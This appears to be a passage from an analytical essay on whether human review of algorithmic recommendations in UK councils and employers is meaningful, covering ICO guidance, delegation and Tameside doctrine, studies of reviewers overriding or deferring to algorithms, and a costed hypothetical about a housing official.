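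The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the regulator dealt with thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, when the evidence indicated that the software was making them. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though successful candidates in the same competition get a human decision. The employer, meanwhile, believes that Article 22C does not apply.

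The ICO lets employers either review every candidate meaningfully or admit that the machine decides and provide the four protections, so employers who rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations meet neither requirement.

### Who has taken the decision

Public bodies must also follow a rule against delegation, under which an official given a power by Parliament may not simply hand it to someone else. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, asks whether this rule could stop officials from leaving their judgement to software. He considers fully automated decisions and augmented ones, like the council's, in which a person acts on a program's recommendation. He concludes that the rule does little to control the augmented ones, because the courts look at who takes the final decision.

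In one case, immigration officers relied on certificates in which colleges confirmed that they had accepted a foreign student. The Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation, since the officers still made the final decision and had refused a significant number of students who held certificates. A certificate was "strong but not conclusive evidence". Butler thinks courts would probably treat a program's recommendation the same way, even if the official had neither the time nor the expertise to examine it.

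The law limits how far an official can defer to someone else's judgment. A housing minister once had a policy of refusing permission to extract minerals whenever the agriculture minister objected. A court ruled this unlawful because it left the housing minister no real discretion. An official who follows a program's recommendations regardless of what else is in the file might break the same rule, but one who sometimes departs from the recommendations is probably safe.

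Butler's concern is that much of the judgement comes earlier, when somebody chooses the data, the type of model and which errors to tolerate. Private developers often make these choices. A senior official cannot review thousands of cases, but could realistically make the important design choices in person. Butler finds a possible template in a case about punts, where a court held that the Conservators of the River Cam had to set the policy on prosecutions themselves, but could let their river manager decide which unlawful punt operators to prosecute. Higher courts have not adopted this way of dividing a power.

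If they did, a council might lawfully automate individual decisions as long as the right people had settled the design. The ICO's draft gives no weight to design. The two positions are compatible because they address different problems, and a council could easily avoid one and not the other. The ICO is concerned with whether anyone considered a particular applicant, and Butler with whether accountable officials or a software company made the policy.

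### A duty to find out whether the program works

Samiul Huq looks for a remedy in a 1976 case about schools. After a local election, Tameside's new council decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, although the previous council had agreed to replace them. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the old plan because he doubted that it could select pupils in time, with teachers threatening not to cooperate. He lost the case. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, held that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

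Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, these reasonable steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The more an authority relies on the system, the more it should find out about it. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, suggests using a similar duty to make public bodies examine the risk of bias in the systems they choose.

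One of Butler's examples shows the kind of problem officials could catch under such a duty. In 2014 the Home Office asked ETS, a company that ran an English test for student visas, to identify candidates who had sent someone else to take it. ETS used voice-recognition software, which flagged 97% of 58,000 results. The Home Office relied on this analysis to withdraw thousands of visas. An official could have questioned whether nearly everyone had cheated without understanding voice recognition.

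Most faulty systems are less obviously faulty than that, and the duty is not very strict. Courts let authorities decide how much to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. They do not step in just because another inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, wants judges to look harder where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test can become more demanding without being reworded, because information about a program's reliability may be central to a decision that rests on the program. That seems right for the visa case. It would help less against a program that is wrong 15% of the time when a competing program is wrong 10% of the time, since a reasonable authority might choose either.

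The applicant must also find out that a program was used, and she normally has to bring her claim within three months. Sales proposes that courts extend this deadline more readily for automated systems, and that authorities disclose how a system works before the claim begins. Even then, the inquiry concerns the program, so a council that tested its software thoroughly could satisfy the duty even if its official never read the applicants' letters.

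### Whether reviewers improve the result

Rules that require a human reviewer assume that the reviewer will catch mistakes. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before using it, and to submit their plans to public review.

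Later research supports much of his first point. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm. Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the economists estimated the accuracy of the overrides with quasi-experimental methods, which use differences that arise without a controlled experiment.

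When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. This may be because they were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have and less likely to overreact to a striking event, though the evidence is only suggestive.

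These figures describe judges, so they do not mean that 90% of overrides were wrong. They also depend on the algorithm, because overriding a poor tool is more likely to improve the decision. In the research on the Public Safety Assessment, the tool made more errors than the judges did.

Reviewers can also fail by leaving a mistake uncorrected. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical pieces of student work, each with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was attributed to a person or an AI, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The experts could then revise the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score remained from an objective rating.

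When the score was too harsh, the error that remained after experts' corrections was 22% larger if they thought an AI had produced the score. For example, if experts left a student 5 points short after correcting a human's score, they would leave the same student about 6 points short after correcting an AI's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to experts' belief that the harsh AI was more able and more responsible, although they randomised only the labels, not those beliefs.

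If officials behave in the same way, they would defer to the machine most when it makes harsh errors such as mistaken refusals, which is when applicants most need them to overrule it. Grading differs from deciding benefits, so the 22% may not carry over. But the two studies suggest that telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not be enough, because they can be too sceptical about one file and too trusting about the next. Public pressure is unlikely to fix this either, because people in the court experiments found a minimal review about as fair as a thorough one.

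### Control without a signature on every case

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where people feared that a machine could kill people and leave nobody responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory with two conditions. Van den Hoven also co-wrote *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which explains the conditions and applies them to automated cars and hiring. The theory treats the machine and the people who work with it as a single system.

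The first condition, tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If a relevant reason changes, the result should be able to change with it, but irrelevant changes should make no difference. The mercury in a thermometer similarly responds to temperature but not to humidity.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs the system or interacts with it must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and its possible effects. Others can then hold that person responsible. A supervisor of an automated car who does not know the traffic rules would not qualify.

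Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and a signature does not meet either. Robodebt would have failed the tracking condition even if an official had signed every letter, because it used average income, which does not depend on the fortnights in which people earned their money.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that meaningful human control is ill-defined, and they ask how to identify the relevant person and that person's reasons. This is easier for a public body than for a car, because Parliament has usually set out in statute what officials should consider when they grant or refuse a payment. Those considerations are many of the reasons that the system should track.

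### Two hundred recommendations in a day

Suppose the council's official receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each. The program recommends 160 payments and 40 refusals. She can open every applicant's form and letter and may reject any recommendation. The program uses the forms but not the letters.

The official meets part of the legal test, since she acts before the council tells anyone the result and has the authority to change it. Neither the Act nor the ICO's draft guidance sets a minimum time. In 2.4 minutes she could confirm that a form lacks a tenancy agreement, but she could not take in a four-page letter about a separation and three months of bank statements. She would therefore not be taking the relevant data into account, and her refusal of that application would be solely automated under the draft guidance. The applicant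 should then get the four protections, but will receive the same signed letter as everyone else, and the council may not know that the protections apply unless its records show how long the official spent on the file.

The other two rules are easier to satisfy. The official still made the final decision, so there is probably no unlawful delegation as long as she does not follow the program blindly. On Huq's reading, the *Tameside* duty depends on what the council found out about the program, which her pace hardly affects.

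She also doesn't have to divide her time equally. If she spent one minute on each payment, she would have eight minutes for each refusal. Many of the payments would then count as solely automated, but people who get the help they asked for have little to contest. The employers' hiring managers did the reverse when they read the promising applications and skimmed the rest.

Suppose an applicant's income looks too high because of one week of overtime, and her letter says so. The program cannot respond to that explanation. If the official has time to read the letter and change the result, the program and the official together track the reason, as the tracking condition requires. If the official doesn't have time, nothing in the letter can affect the result. The council could test this by putting pairs of files that differ only in the letter into the official's queue and checking whether the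 results ever differ.

The tracing condition is hard for either the official or the supplier to meet. The official knows the housing rules but not why the program reached its recommendation, and the supplier may know the program but not the rules. The council's head of housing might meet the condition if she helped to choose what the program aims at, knows how often it is wrong and can explain both. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, so she should also be able to switch it off. The arrangement could therefore pass the tracing condition because of her, even if she never opens a file. It could still fail the tracking condition because the official who handles the files is too rushed.

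*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes an official in a similar position. She rates job applicants with software because her managers encourage it and she has no time to do anything else. She was poorly trained, so she does not know that the software is unsuitable for some applicants. Asked for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the software seemed the fairest method available. Loi and Spielkamp argue that this answer is unsatisfactory, but that blaming her does not produce a better one, because her managers share the responsibility. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* reports that London councils increasingly designate an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system. This does little for applicants if the officer works under the same pressure and with the same poor training.

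### What the council would have to change

The council would need to change four things, and each has a price:

- The official needs more time. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, one person can complete 40 a day, so 200 would take five people. The wages of the other four could easily cancel the savings from the program.
- She needs better information, including the main factors behind each recommendation and how often the program is wrong about similar applicants. The council would have to pay for testing, and perhaps for changes to the software. She might also defer less if she formed her own view before seeing the recommendation, but then the program would save her very little work.
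- She needs real power to depart from the recommendation. Her managers could not set targets for agreeing with it, and Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) notes that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding it. The price is some consistency, because two officials may treat the same facts differently.
- Somebody senior must be able to answer for the program, which means explaining it to applicants and courts and having the authority to change or stop it. People with that knowledge are scarce and expensive, and the council may have to pay a supplier more for access to the design.

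Time is the most expensive of these because the council pays for it with every application, whereas it pays for an accountable manager once, however many people apply. A council with little money might therefore be tempted to appoint the manager and leave the official with her 2.4 minutes. The manager could find a general fault in the program and correct it for everyone, but that would not help the woman whose overtime appears only in her letter.

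### When overriding makes things worse

Giving officials more power over the machine can also produce worse decisions. Suppose the program is right in 180 of the 200 cases, and the council tells the official to reject 20 recommendations a day to prove that she is exercising judgement. If she chooses no better than at random, as most of the bail judges did, she will on average correct 2 mistakes and make 18 new ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 36. To avoid adding mistakes overall, at least half of the recommendations she rejects would have to be wrong, but only a tenth of all the recommendations are.

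Overrides can make decisions less equal too. An official in a hurry will notice a letter that is clear, moving and well organised, perhaps because a welfare adviser helped to write it. Another applicant in the same situation who writes poor English is left with the program's refusal. If the official is prejudiced, that also affects which refusals she overrides. Sales argues that in areas like immigration and welfare, no official could check a decision against all the earlier ones, but an automated system can apply the same approach every time.

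But he also quotes a warning from an older case that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". A program that ignores every letter treats applicants alike in one sense, but it is harder on those whose circumstances do not fit the form. Discretion does not always make decisions less equal, since the best bail judges improved on the algorithm's fairness as well as its accuracy.

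The arithmetic is a good argument against quotas for overrides, but a much weaker one against the power to override, which the official can use sparingly. If she rejected only five recommendations, all of them wrong because of facts that the program could not have had, the number of mistakes would fall from 20 to 15. The law does not require a quota either. In 2019, according to Data Protection Report, the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed the output. An official could agree with all 200 recommendations after examining each of them.

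The council can learn little about its reviewers from how often they agree with the machine, so it needs another way to check them. It could occasionally add files with recommendations it knows are wrong, some too harsh and some too lenient. It could then count how many of these each official corrects and how many sound recommendations she wrongly changes, and send difficult cases to the officials who do best. The results would also give the council the kind of evidence Green wanted agencies to have.

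The council could instead let the program decide and provide the Article 22C protections. If 20 of the 200 applicants objected, the official would have 24 minutes for each of them, ten times as long as before. But applicants who were too ill or frightened to object would get no human attention. The council might also lack the legal power to automate these decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, and Sales thinks automating a discretionary power without oversight from the person who holds it may be unlawful.

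If the council keeps the official, it can still give applicants the protections that Article 22C does not require. It could tell them that a program recommended the refusal by adding one sentence to the letter, though the official would then spend more time dealing with their replies.
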